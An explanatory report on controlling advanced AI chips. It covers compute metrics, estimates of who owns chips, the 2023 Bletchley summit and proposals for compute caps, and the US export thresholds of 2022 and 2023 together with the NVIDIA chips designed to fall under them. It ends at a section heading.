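# Non-proliferation controls on advanced AI chips: what can be measured and what can be enforced

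## Why AI chips can be counted and controlled

Non-proliferation controls on AI chips are laws, licences and proposed treaties that limit who may hold the processors used for advanced AI systems, how many they may hold, or what they may do with them. The United States has developed the main set of these rules since October 2022, chiefly to restrict China. The idea comes from nuclear policy, where governments try to stop weapons from spreading by restricting the materials needed to make them. This approach can work for chips only if they are hard to make and hard to hide, and if limits on them can be stated in a measurable unit.

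An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. A model is a very large collection of numbers, and training repeatedly adjusts those numbers to improve the model's output. Nearly all of the work is multiplying and adding big tables of numbers. Most of the multiplications do not depend on one another, so a chip that does thousands at once finishes far sooner than an ordinary processor that does a few at a time. Graphics chips already worked this way, and researchers began training neural networks on them around 2010–2012. The American company NVIDIA has since made its graphics line the standard hardware for AI. Its H100, launched in late 2022, was the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, according to *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research institute Epoch AI. Google and Amazon design their own chips, the TPU and the Trainium.

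One advanced AI chip is nowhere near enough to train a leading model. Engineers measure the total work of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication, and the speed of a chip or cluster in operations per second (FLOP/s). NVIDIA rates the H100 at about 989 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. At its rated speed, it would take one H100 about 320 years to do that much work. Ten thousand H100s could do it in about twelve days, though real runs would take longer because chips run below their rated speed.

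To make ten thousand chips work as one machine, the developer splits the model and its data among them. The chips exchange intermediate results throughout the training run, so they usually sit close together in one large data center, connected by very fast networks. *How AI Chips Are Made*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites an analysis in which larger numbers of chips account for about 40% of the growth in training compute, longer runs for about 33% and faster chips for about 27%. Epoch AI estimates that the largest single site had the computing power of about 80,000 H100s in August 2024 and about 300,000 in June 2025.

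### Why hardware and not data or algorithms

The standard case for governing AI hardware comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024), a paper by nineteen researchers from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities. AI development has three technical inputs: data, algorithms and computing power ("compute"). The paper lists four properties that set compute apart: it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and very few firms can produce it. Data and algorithms are information, so nobody can take them back once they have been published or copied, and many people can use them at once. The same is true of a finished model, which is a file. A chip can be in only one place at a time, and a seller can keep it from a buyer by refusing to ship it.

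Large AI data centers can be detected because thousands of chips in one place need a large building, a heavy power supply and a lot of cooling. Epoch AI's researchers have no legal powers and work from permits, company documents and satellite images, yet in September 2026 their *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute. More than half of the world's compute is still unmapped, and the sites mapped so far were probably the easiest to find.

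Remote access weakens excludability, because a customer can use chips in another country over a network without importing them. A government that wants to exclude a user therefore has to regulate the companies that rent out chips as well as those that sell them.

Researchers disagree about how quantifiable computing power is. Sastry and colleagues write that it "can be easily measured, reported, and verified." Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey by a computer engineer at the University of Chester, objects that European, American and British policy has all relied on figures that developers report about themselves, and that none of the three has an independent technical means of checking them. Both claims can be true if one distinguishes capacity from use. Anyone can calculate capacity by multiplying the rated speed on a chip's data sheet by the number of chips.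 What those chips computed last month is much harder to establish, and so far mostly depends on the word of whoever ran them.

Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that controlling compute has limits. Better algorithms let a developer do more with the same chips, and some narrow models could be dangerous while using too little compute for any chip rule to catch. They recommend exempting small-scale computing from controls.

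### From ASML's machines to the server rack

The fourth property is the small number of producers at several stages of a chip's manufacture. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC uses these machines and fabricates almost all of the world's most advanced logic chips, including those designed by NVIDIA, which has no chip factory of its own. The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed it data fast enough to keep it working. Only SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make this memory. TSMC then mounts the processor and memory side by side in a single package, using a process called CoWoS. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how states could enforce AI agreements,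 finds no alternative to CoWoS at comparable scale or yield.

Making an H100 depends on at least two companies that have little or no competition, ASML and TSMC. A government with influence over either one can affect the global supply of such chips, and an inspector counting new chips would need to visit only a few buildings.

After packaging, server builders fit the chips into servers, which go to cloud companies, AI developers and thousands of smaller customers. According to Epoch AI's description of its methods, NVIDIA often sells through server manufacturers or other distributors, so its immediate customer may not be the company that runs the chip. Control is strongest at the factory and weakest in the resale market, where diversion (moving a legally exported chip to a buyer or country for which it had no licence) takes place.

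Chip manufacturing will not stay this concentrated forever, and Huawei already supplies China with AI chips of its own design. Ansari argues that the current concentration gives governments a limited window to act. On-chip mechanisms to meter a chip's work might take up to four years to develop and another four to spread widely, which is about as long as he expects the window to last.

### Units for writing a limit down

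A rule about chips needs a measure that a manufacturer cannot change by relabelling the product. Raw FLOP/s will not do, since the figure depends on how long the numbers are: an H100 does about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. The American export rules therefore use *total processing performance* (TPP), a chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, times the bit length of the operation. For the H100:

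989 × 16 = 15,824, or about 15,800.

At 8 bits the rate doubles and the bit length halves, so the TPP hardly changes. TPP uses the "dense" rate. NVIDIA also advertises a rate twice as high, which applies only when half of the numbers in a calculation are zeros that the chip can skip. The main American limit of October 2023 was a TPP of 4,800.

By 2026 the H100 was well behind the newest chips. Google's TPUv7 does about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations per second, which implies a TPP of roughly 36,000. Epoch AI's *AI chips* gives figures for Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, that imply a similar TPP. It lists about 800,000 chips in the third quarter of 2026, with the computing power of 2 million H100s. Each chip therefore averages 2.5 H100s, or a TPP near 40,000. NVIDIA has moved from the H100's generation to Blackwell and has begun shipping the next one, Rubin.

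A limit on TPP alone leaves a loophole. A designer could split an H100 into four equal chips, each with a TPP of about 3,950, which is under the 2023 limit, and a buyer could wire four of them together again. A limit on *performance density*, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon, closes much of this loophole because splitting a chip into equal parts doesn't change its density. The H100's processor measures about 814 square millimetres, so the whole chip and each quarter would have a density of about 19.4.

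Analysts measure stocks of mixed hardware in *H100-equivalents*. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak dense 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. A million TPUv7s are therefore 2.3 million H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent corresponds to a total processing performance (TPP) of about 15,800, and converting between the two units introduces little error.

All of these figures are theoretical. They leave out how quickly a chip can fetch data from memory and exchange data with neighbouring chips, which has begun to matter. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents, measured by an index that includes memory and communication, had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while plain computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. A limit on TPP or H100-equivalents would have missed much of the extra growth in capacity to run agents.

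### How many there are, and who owns them

Chip makers do not consistently publish their sales, so Epoch AI estimates them from company revenue, typical prices, analysts' reports and occasional direct disclosures. It then assigns the chips to owners. Koopmanschap and Barten report Epoch AI's totals as follows.

| Owner | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that Epoch AI could name | 15.7 million | 78% |
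| Chinese customers, as one group | 1.12 million | 5.5% |
| Others, known and unknown | 3.36 million | 17% |
| Total | about 20.2 million | |

These figures are in H100-equivalents, a measure of computing power, although Koopmanschap and Barten call them "chips." Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the total sold by the end of 2025 at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts the Chinese share at just over 5% of computing power, which is consistent with the 1.12 million figure. The number of physical chips is different because a new TPU counts as more than two H100s and an older chip may count as a fraction of one.

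Five American companies (Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own about 71% of the world's AI compute. Google alone has around 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the total. A regulator could therefore count most of this compute by inspecting five companies.

Epoch AI says that most of its estimates for particular chips could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Chips also take months to install after delivery, so fewer were running at the end of 2025 than had been sold, perhaps 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents. The figure for China excludes smuggled chips and any foreign chips that Chinese companies rent. A later Epoch AI count, which uses customs records to estimate where chips went, puts about 10% of the AI compute sold since 2022 in China. The periods and methods differ, so the gap between 5% and 10% does not measure smuggling, but it does show how much the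 estimate depends on whether chips are counted by buyer or by location.

It also matters who uses the chips. OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), but owned very few of them. It rents from Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave and others.

### The comparison with nuclear material

Non-proliferation means keeping a weapon or dangerous technology from spreading to those who do not have it. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher whom Ansari quotes, has called the American chip rules "the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime." Belfield also co-wrote the paper by Sastry and colleagues, which has an appendix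 comparing compute with uranium.

Much of the comparison between enriched uranium and advanced chips holds. Both are physical goods that only a few very expensive plants can produce, and both matter in quantity, since a gram of uranium is not enough to make a bomb and neither is a single H100 enough to train a frontier model. Ansari also thinks chip hardware should aim for the same standard as IAEA inspectors, who try to make cheating likely to be detected rather than impossible.

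But AI chips differ greatly from nuclear material, most of all in their civilian use. Epoch AI estimates that the five AI developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the world's total at the end of 2025. Much of the rest is used to select advertisements, recommend videos or run smaller models. Nuclear power is a civilian industry too, but power reactors mostly run on uranium enriched far below weapons grade, so inspectors can test for a physical difference. No physical property distinguishes an H100 that ranks advertisements from one that trains a frontier model, and the same chip can be switched from one job to the other overnight.

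Unlike uranium, chips also improve every year. The amount of new computing capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. As chips get faster, a limit on their number allows more total computing power, and a limit on speed per chip covers more ordinary products. A country that loses access to new chips falls behind even if it keeps every chip it has, so a supply cut-off starts to have an effect within a few years, whereas a stock of highly enriched uranium stays dangerous for as long as anyone keeps it.

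Chips are also harder to detect than uranium, which is radioactive and leaves traces that inspectors can find by wiping a wall. A chip in a crate emits nothing that distinguishes it from other electronics. A running cluster draws power and sheds heat, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellites to find sites reliably only above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. Anyone with an account and a credit card can also rent a chip over the internet, which is impossible with uranium enrichment.

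### Five questions for any control

The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" of nuclear material as the amount from which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out. For uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, that amount is 25 kilograms. Governments have not agreed on an equivalent amount for chips, so anyone who proposes a measurable control has to supply one and answer four other questions.

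1. **What do officials count?** They might count the speed of each chip, the number of chips in a country or a building, or the total FLOP of a training run. A limit on each chip does nothing about a buyer who links up a great many slower ones.
2. **Where does the limit lie?** It needs a number and a unit. Given how fast the hardware changes, it also needs somebody with the power to move the number.
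3. **Who is bound?** The candidates are the designer, the distributor, the data center's owner and the developer who rents from it. A duty on owners alone would hardly touch OpenAI.
4. **How does anyone check compliance?** An inspector can count chips in a known building. Checking a buyer's declared purpose takes some evidence beyond the declaration, such as a know-your-customer check by the seller or confirmation of where the chips are.
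5. **What follows a breach?** A company can lose its licence or pay a fine, and a smuggler can go to prison. A state that breaks a treaty faces only what other states are willing to do about it.

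## The 2023 Bletchley Park summit and the measures it left out

Governments first had a chance to answer these questions together on 1 and 2 November 2023, when Britain held the first international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. About 150 people attended, including ministers from the United States and China, leaders of AI companies, and academics. In the preceding weeks, researchers and campaigners had proposed several ways to monitor or limit computing power, including a numerical worldwide cap, but the governments adopted none of them.

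### Proposals before the summit

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that had called in March for a pause of at least six months on the largest AI experiments, made some of the milder requests in *FLI recommendations for the UK Global AI Safety Summit* (2023). Its draft summit declaration would have governments agree to monitor organisations with large concentrations of AI compute. Its plan for the following months went further. Governments would map their large data centers and the chip supply chain, and would require developers to report large training runs and eventually to obtain licences for them. The institute gave no figure for "large", but said that the most capable systems need several thousand cutting-edge chips.

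Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, made the clearest demand for control of the chips themselves. They pointed out that most companies anywhere in the world could buy H100s, except for the few buyers already under American export controls, and that nobody tracked where the chips went. They called for a directory of chips, and for export controls on AI chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment against any state that stayed out of their proposed agreement or broke it. The agreement would ban advanced AI development everywhere except in MAGIC, a single secure laboratory under international control. They set no limit on how many chips a country or company could hold, and their only figure was a training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

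In *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) built a proposal for the summit around the same figure. Both worked for the campaign group Control AI, and Miotti also worked for the AI company Conjecture. Only MAGIC could train a model above a "moratorium threshold" of 10²⁴ FLOP, which they described as around the size of ChatGPT. Above a lower "danger threshold", for which they gave no figure, a company would first have to convince a regulator that the risk of extinction was acceptably low. They admitted that experts did not yet know how to show this. Most AI development would fall below both thresholds and continue as before.

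Under the proposed timetable, one major country would impose a compute cap at home and draft a treaty, other countries would receive the draft at a second summit six months after Bletchley, and most of the major AI powers would sign within a year. States that refused would face export controls on advanced chips and possibly sanctions. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) provides a treaty text whose main provision bans developing AI systems with more than an agreed amount of computation.

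The proposed cap was only a tenth of the figure in the EU's AI Act, and a thousand H100s running at their rated speed would reach it in about twelve days. A cluster of that size draws roughly one megawatt, a tenth of the smallest draw that Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably find. An inspector would therefore need information from inside the data center. Hausenloy and colleagues expected cloud companies to provide it, which they said already track the size of training runs for business reasons and could refuse to run anything above the limit. Cloud companies could not catch a developer using its own chips, so enforcement would also need something like the chip directory.

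In both papers Miotti and his co-authors accepted that the cap would have to come down as algorithms improved. Each reduction would bring smaller clusters under the rule and make cheating harder to spot.

The protest group PauseAI (2023) went to Bletchley Park to demand an immediate and indefinite pause in frontier AI research. It wanted "hardware restrictions" to apply before training starts, because a new capability is hard to contain once a model has it, but it did not specify in its summit demands which hardware or how much. In its wider proposal, PauseAI called for a treaty signed by every UN member and an agency similar to the IAEA. The group did not expect the summit to deliver this. Matt Clifford, the Prime Minister's representative for the summit, had called a pause premature and said he did not expect "hard controls". Chatham House also predicted that the summit would not deliver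 a new international regulatory framework (*The UK AI summit can succeed by generating momentum for effective governance*, 26 October 2023).

Scientists from China and the West had meanwhile agreed on less drastic measures. Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both Turing Award winners, convened the group in October with Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University, according to FAR.AI's *Leading Scientists Call for Global Action at International Dialogue on AI Safety* (2023). In a joint statement, the scientists asked governments to monitor large data centers and to require registration of models above a certain level of capability, including open-source copies. They did not specify the capability level or the size of data center, and they did not ask for a limit on chips. But a limit on chips cannot work without some monitoring of data centers, which prominent Chinese researchers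 had now endorsed.

### What the governments agreed

The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. They recognised that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and resolved to study the risks together and develop national policies, which could differ. By frontier AI they mainly meant highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. That definition sets no measurable threshold, and the standard changes whenever a better model appears. The Declaration imposes no legal duties on companies, provides for no inspections and sets no consequences for a breach. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, called it a statement of intent.

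A smaller group went a little further on the second day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records a plan by ten countries, the EU and companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to collaborate on testing the next generation of models before and after release. Governments would build their own testing capacity and share results when it was safe to do so. Neither China nor any Chinese company took part. A company could withhold its model without breaking any law, and the plan did not provide for stopping a release after a bad test result. Shortly after the summit, an MP told PoliticsHome that a government that found something dangerous would have to act, but that "the mechanism for acting has not been determined."

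Britain and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute to do such testing, and Britain commissioned Bengio to lead an international report on the state of the science. South Korea agreed to co-host a small virtual summit within six months, and France agreed to host the next in-person summit a year later.

### Computing power in the summit's documents

The Declaration does not mention chips, hardware or computing power. Neither do the summaries of the eight roundtables in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023). The roundtable on loss of control, chaired by the Singaporean minister Josephine Teo, came closest. Its summary raises the possibility of greater restrictions on some frontier development, "or potentially even a pause", and notes that such measures depend on whether governments can keep "bad actors" from getting round them. A pause requires some way to find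 out who is still training, and counting chips is one of the few available, but the summary does not discuss methods. The summary of the scientists' roundtable includes a remark that model size matters in deciding what to release openly, but gives no number.

The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) reports that Prime Minister Rishi Sunak attributed AI's unprecedented speed to better chips and more computing power. Some participants considered access to data and compute among the most critical needs for AI safety. Where participants themselves raised compute, they wanted more people to have it. Britain was also acquiring more, and halfway through the summit HPE and Dell announced new supercomputers that the British government was helping to pay for.

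The chair also listed eight "more ambitious policies" for future summits. They include making the companies' voluntary commitments legally binding, requiring proof of safety before deployment, requiring an infallible off-switch for AI in critical infrastructure, and having governments test models early in training. None of the eight concerns hardware, although a government can test a model early in training only if it knows that the training has begun. These documents are summaries, so they may omit a discussion of chip limits that took place in a session.

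### The critics and what they wanted

In *The Bletchley Park artificial intelligence summit*, the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, dismissed the Declaration as a jumble of platitudes that added no new mechanism or other concrete measure to existing agreements. It viewed the testing plan more favorably, provided that the companies cooperated and the work started soon enough. It also asked what would happen with China and Chinese companies.

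The technology site ITPro, in *The UK's hollow AI Safety Summit has only emphasized global divides*, complained of "a clear lack of steps for regulating the technology". Wu Zhaohui, China's vice minister of science and technology, and others had called for a framework to share safety research, but ITPro noted that the summit ended without a firm plan for one. Martha Bennett, an analyst at the research company Forrester, expected the Declaration to have no real effect on regulation. She saw more substance in the EU's AI Act, the American executive order of 30 October and the G7's guidelines.

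Several academics in the University of Oxford's *Oxford AI experts comment on the outcomes* had similar doubts. The philosopher Carissa Véliz said the summit would succeed if it led to an adequate and binding international agreement, and fail if it left only "a toothless and vague declaration" and some nice photographs. She wanted Britain to start by regulating AI at home and to give technology executives less prominence. Keegan McBride, who researches AI and government, thought the Declaration was unlikely to achieve much.

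Control AI objected that the Declaration did not name extinction as a risk and that Sunak had left it out of his closing speech. PauseAI welcomed tests before deployment as a step in the right direction but still wanted rules that apply before training. Miotti and Wasil had published a scale for judging the summit before it took place. An "adequate" result required governments to acknowledge a risk of extinction and agree in principle to limit the scaling of AI, and an "excellent" one required them to agree that there should be concrete limits. The summit was "insufficient" on this scale because the Declaration neither acknowledges a risk of extinction nor includes an agreement to limit scaling.

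Others thought the summit had already paid too much attention to extreme risks. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute said the summit's organisers had ignored a decade of research on the harms of existing systems by focusing on frontier AI, and he wanted hard regulation of those existing systems. Lulu Shi, also at Oxford, cited surveillance as an example, which she said had been punishing people from marginalised groups. A limit on H100s would have done very little to address either complaint.

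The Lowy Institute, ITPro and the Oxford academics did not mention chip controls or the H100. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis had called for such controls before the summit, as had the Future of Life Institute and PauseAI in vaguer terms. The critics were right that Bletchley produced nothing measurable, but most of them wanted national laws, serious testing or a binding treaty, and did not propose anything that could be counted.

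### The case for the summit

Lennart Heim, a co-author of the paper by Sastry and colleagues on governing AI through compute, judged the summit a success. Before the summit, Garfinkel and Heim had set out possible goals for it in *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, and Heim went through them one by one afterwards.

| Goal | What Heim counted towards it |
|---|---|
| Shared commitments and consensus statements from states | The Bletchley Declaration |
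| Seeds of new international institutions | The British and American AI Safety Institutes, which would work together |
| Attention for British AI policy | Too early to tell |
| Commitments from AI developers | Safety policies that leading companies had published |
| Awareness of risks and policy options | The Declaration and a British report on frontier AI |
| Annual summits and further discussion | South Korea in six months, then France |

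None of these headings mentions hardware, although the Future of Life Institute had recommended Heim to the summit's organisers as an expert on the subject. The goals are reasonable for a first meeting, but a summit could achieve all of them without imposing any limits.

Ian Hogarth, chair of the British government's AI taskforce, claimed four results from the summit: twenty-eight countries and the EU had agreed that AI poses significant risks, leading companies had agreed to work with governments on testing, Britain had found partners for this work in the United States and Singapore, and there would be two more summits. The companies' only commitment among these was the testing agreement, which was voluntary.

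Robert Trager, director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, defended the summit with more reservations in comments to the University of Oxford. He thought Bengio's report could do for AI what the UN's climate panel does for climate change, and he welcomed the recognition that governments need to monitor AI development as well as deployment. But he also said that the summit had not established an agreed path to international standards and oversight, and that it was unclear who would build one. His colleague Ciaran Martin, who teaches the management of public organisations, was less demanding and thought the alternative to this summit was no summit at all.

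### Chip limits with China in the room

The defenders also gave Britain credit for getting China to attend. Before the summit, Garfinkel and Heim had called it a possibly "critical and fleeting opportunity" to bring China into the governance of AI. John Tasioulas, director of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, called China's participation perhaps the summit's biggest achievement, because global regulation would mean little without China. According to the newsletter *AI Safety in China #4*, Sunak was pleased that China had signed the same text as everyone else and called this "a good start".

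Two weeks before the summit, however, the United States had tightened its chip controls against China. Gina Raimondo, the American commerce secretary who shared a stage with Wu, led the department whose Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes those controls. According to *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023), Raimondo called on nations to seek "global solutions to global problems" even while they compete vigorously. The Chinese delegation would probably have seen a proposal to limit chips as an attempt to get China to endorse the American export rules.

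The proposed compute cap would have faced a related problem. Miotti and Wasil wanted to bring in reluctant states by threatening their supply of advanced chips, but American rules already barred China from buying the best ones, so the threat had lost much of its force. An offer to restore the supply might have worked better, but the United States would have had to trade away rules it had strengthened only the month before. It would also have had to hold its own leading companies to the same cap, and each country would have needed some way to check the other's data centers.

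The governments at Bletchley showed little of the trust this would require. Oliver Dowden, Britain's deputy prime minister, said that some sessions were for "like-minded countries" and that it might not be appropriate for China to join them. The Chinese state-linked newspaper Global Times reported the remark in *China, US, UK sign declaration to lay groundwork for AI global governance*. Wu did attend closed meetings of government leaders on the second day, but nobody acknowledged this publicly at the time. In his speech, he called for wider access to AI technology, through open-source licences and a greater voice for developing countries, a goal that is hard to combine with a limit on who may own the hardware.

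A binding limit on chips was therefore very unlikely, and the British hosts had not sought one. Governments might have accepted a weaker measure, in which each promised to identify the large AI data centers on its own territory and exchange the totals. Chinese and Western scientists had just asked for monitoring of data centers, and this measure would have required no foreign inspectors and no change to the export rules. But China had a reason to refuse, because the disclosure would have shown Washington how well the chip controls were working.

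### The summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

Before the Seoul summit of May 2024, the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, asked governments to recognise any advanced model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP or more as high-risk and to prohibit its open-source release. This threshold was ten times the cap Miotti and Wasil had wanted, and crossing it would have triggered regulation, not a ban on training. Garfinkel, Anderljung and colleagues had more modest hopes in *Goals for the Second AI Safety Summit*. They considered Bletchley "largely a success" and wanted Seoul to keep governments committed to the summit series and begin a long-term plan for it.

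*What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit* (Dennis, Clifford and colleagues, January 2025) listed what the summit series had achieved: safety commitments from leading companies, the launch of the International AI Safety Report, and a declaration signed by nearly 30 countries and the EU. The list included no threshold for training computation and no limit on chips. Neither the Paris summit in February 2025 nor the New Delhi summit in February 2026 appears to have adopted either. Governments have left limits on hardware to national law, chiefly the American export rules.

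## The American limit on the performance of each exported chip

US rules set a performance limit above which nobody may send an AI chip to China without the government's permission. BIS set the limit in October 2022 and changed how it measures performance a year later, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. After each version of the rules, NVIDIA designed new chips that stayed just within the limit. Since April 2025, the government has also reversed itself several times on which chips it will allow.

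### Who needs a licence

A chip that needs a licence can still be exported if BIS grants one. BIS keeps a list of controlled goods with a technical description of each, and advanced AI chips come under entry 3A090. If a company's chip matches that description and the entry covers the destination, the company must apply for a licence and name the buyer and the intended use. BIS consults other departments, including Defense and State, and decides according to a published review policy. Under a "presumption of denial" it refuses almost every application, while under "case-by-case review" it considers each one on its merits. The government can therefore reopen a trade by changing the review policy without changing the technical limit.

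The licence requirement also applies after a chip has left the United States. According to *BIS Implements New Chinese Supercomputer and Semiconductor Manufacturing Export Controls* (2022), by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, the 2022 rule covers exports, reexports and transfers within China. A reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another. A Malaysian distributor who sells an H100 to a buyer in Shanghai needs an American licence, even though neither company is American. The Shanghai buyer would need another licence to resell the chip to a company in Beijing.

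TSMC makes most of these chips in Taiwan. BIS regulates them through "foreign direct product" rules, which extend American jurisdiction to goods that foreign factories make with certain American technology, software or equipment. Almost every advanced chip factory uses some, so TSMC may need an American licence to deliver a chip that a Chinese company designed.

In 2023 BIS extended the requirement to more than forty other countries, to make it harder to buy chips there and pass them on. BIS also applied it to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, wherever they take delivery. The Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company now needs a licence to buy an H100 for a data center in Singapore, but the 2023 change did not require one to rent the same chip from somebody else.

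### The 2022 test and the chips that passed it

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) applied the licence requirement to a chip only if it had both a processing performance of 4,800 or more, in the unit now called TPP, and fast enough links for carrying data between chips. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022), a law firm's guide, gives the threshold for those links as 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more, counting all of a chip's connections in both directions except those to its memory. The summary also records a presumption of denial for licences to most buyers in China.

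BIS had in effect set these limits just below NVIDIA's A100, the main AI chip before the H100. The A100 has a TPP of 4,992, and its links run at 600 GB/s.

Because a chip had to meet both conditions, a designer could avoid the rule by failing either one. NVIDIA slowed the A100's links to 400 GB/s and sold the result in China as the A800. It then cut the H100's links from 900 to 400 GB/s and sold that version there as the H800. Both chips kept the full TPP of the originals and needed no licence.

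The link condition was meant to slow training runs, because chips with slower links wait longer for one another's results. But engineers can avoid much of the delay by keeping the parts of a model that communicate most on the same chip, or by sending one batch of results while the chip calculates the next. A buyer who runs a model small enough to fit on a single chip hardly needs the links. The 2022 rule therefore held back large training clusters somewhat and did very little to limit other uses.

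### The 2023 test

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the link condition. BIS explained that chips below the 2022 limits had still been useful for training, as the trade publication Export Compliance Daily reported. The new test uses TPP and performance density (TPP per square millimetre of silicon). Export Compliance Daily lists several overlapping bands, which come to this for a data center chip:

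| TPP | Performance density at which the control begins |
|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any |
| 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 |
| 1,600 to just under 2,400 | 3.2 |
| under 1,600 | no control |

A chip with a TPP under 4,800 and a density of at least 5.92 faces the same treatment as one above 4,800. For chips between the lower limits and 5.92, an exporter could notify BIS of a planned sale and go ahead if BIS did not object.

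The density limits cover smaller chips made by dividing up an H100's design. A quarter or an eighth of an H100 needs a licence because its density is still 19.4. A tenth does not, because its TPP is 1,582 and the control starts at 1,600. Rebuilding one H100 from ten such chips takes ten packages and a great deal of wiring, and BIS evidently accepted the risk that someone would do it.

A designer can also spread a modest amount of performance over a lot of silicon. To sell a chip with a TPP just under 4,800, the designer has to bring the density below 1.6, which takes about 3,000 square millimetres, nearly four times the area of the H100's processor (814 square millimetres). Silicon made with cheap, older processes does not count towards this area. For a chip with a TPP just under 2,400, the density only has to stay below 3.2, so 750 square millimetres is enough, which is less than the area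 of the H100's processor.

NVIDIA made the H20 from the same silicon as the H100 but switched off most of its arithmetic capacity. This left a TPP of 2,368, about 1.3% under the limit of 2,400. The chip's performance density, which is TPP divided by the die area of 814 mm², is 2.9.

The table below applies both tests to the chip designed for each rule, the H100, and the H200, an updated H100 with larger and faster memory. All figures are for the most powerful version of each chip.

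| | H100 | H800 | H20 | H200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 15,824 | 15,824 | 2,368 | 15,824 |
| Link speed, GB/s | 900 | 400 | 900 | 900 |
| Performance density | 19.4 | 19.4 | 2.9 | 19.4 |
| Memory bandwidth, GB/s (in neither test) | 3,350 | 3,350 | 4,000 | 4,800 |
| Licence for China, 2022 test | needed | not needed | not needed | needed |
| Licence for China, 2023 test | needed | needed | not needed | needed |

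The link speeds cover only NVIDIA's own connections between chips. The 2022 test also counted the ordinary connection to the rest of the server, which adds about 130 GB/s and changes none of the results.

The 2023 test covered some products not made for data centers. NVIDIA's RTX 4090, a graphics card for computer games, has a TPP of about 5,300. NVIDIA released a slower card for China with a TPP of about 4,700. The density limits did not apply to that card because they exempt chips not designed or marketed for data centers.

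### Why the H20 is good at running models

The H20 has about 15% of the H100's TPP, but its links are just as fast and its memory is faster. Memory bandwidth, the rate at which the chip can read data from its memory, matters most when a model is generating text, because the chip must reread the model's numbers for each token (a word or part of a word) it produces.

A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, fills 70 gigabytes. To generate one token, a chip must read the whole model from memory, which takes an H20 17.5 milliseconds and an H100 about 21. The arithmetic is roughly two operations per parameter, or 140 billion operations, which takes the H20 about half a millisecond and the H100 less than a tenth of one. Both chips spend nearly all their time reading from memory, so for a single user the H20 is about 20% faster, despite having less than a sixth of the H100's TPP.

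The H20's advantage disappears when a chip serves many users at once. The chip can read the model once to produce everybody's next token, so the reading time stays the same while the arithmetic increases with every user. In this example the H20 reaches the limit of its arithmetic at about 37 users, and the H100 overtakes it at about 44. With 300 users the H100 is between six and seven times as fast. The calculation leaves out the stored record of each conversation, which the chip also has to read from memory. Long conversations make memory more important, which favours the H20.

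The H20 was therefore poorly suited to the most compute-intensive stage of training but well suited to running models. Running models is now also part of training, because developers have a model generate many attempts at a problem and reinforce the ones that succeed.

TPP measures only one of the resources a chip needs, and a designer who has to reduce TPP will keep the others. Performance density has the same limitation because it is TPP divided by area. BIS's rules became inconsistent on this point in December 2024, when it restricted sales to China of high-bandwidth memory as a separate component but still let Chinese companies buy the memory attached to an H20.

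Limiting more specifications would leave designers less room to work around the rule, but it would also complicate the rule and restrict more chips that nobody was worried about. A buyer could still compensate for a limit on each chip's bandwidth by using more chips, and the rules of 2022 and 2023 did not limit how many H20s a Chinese company could own.

### From a ban on the H20 to sales of the H200

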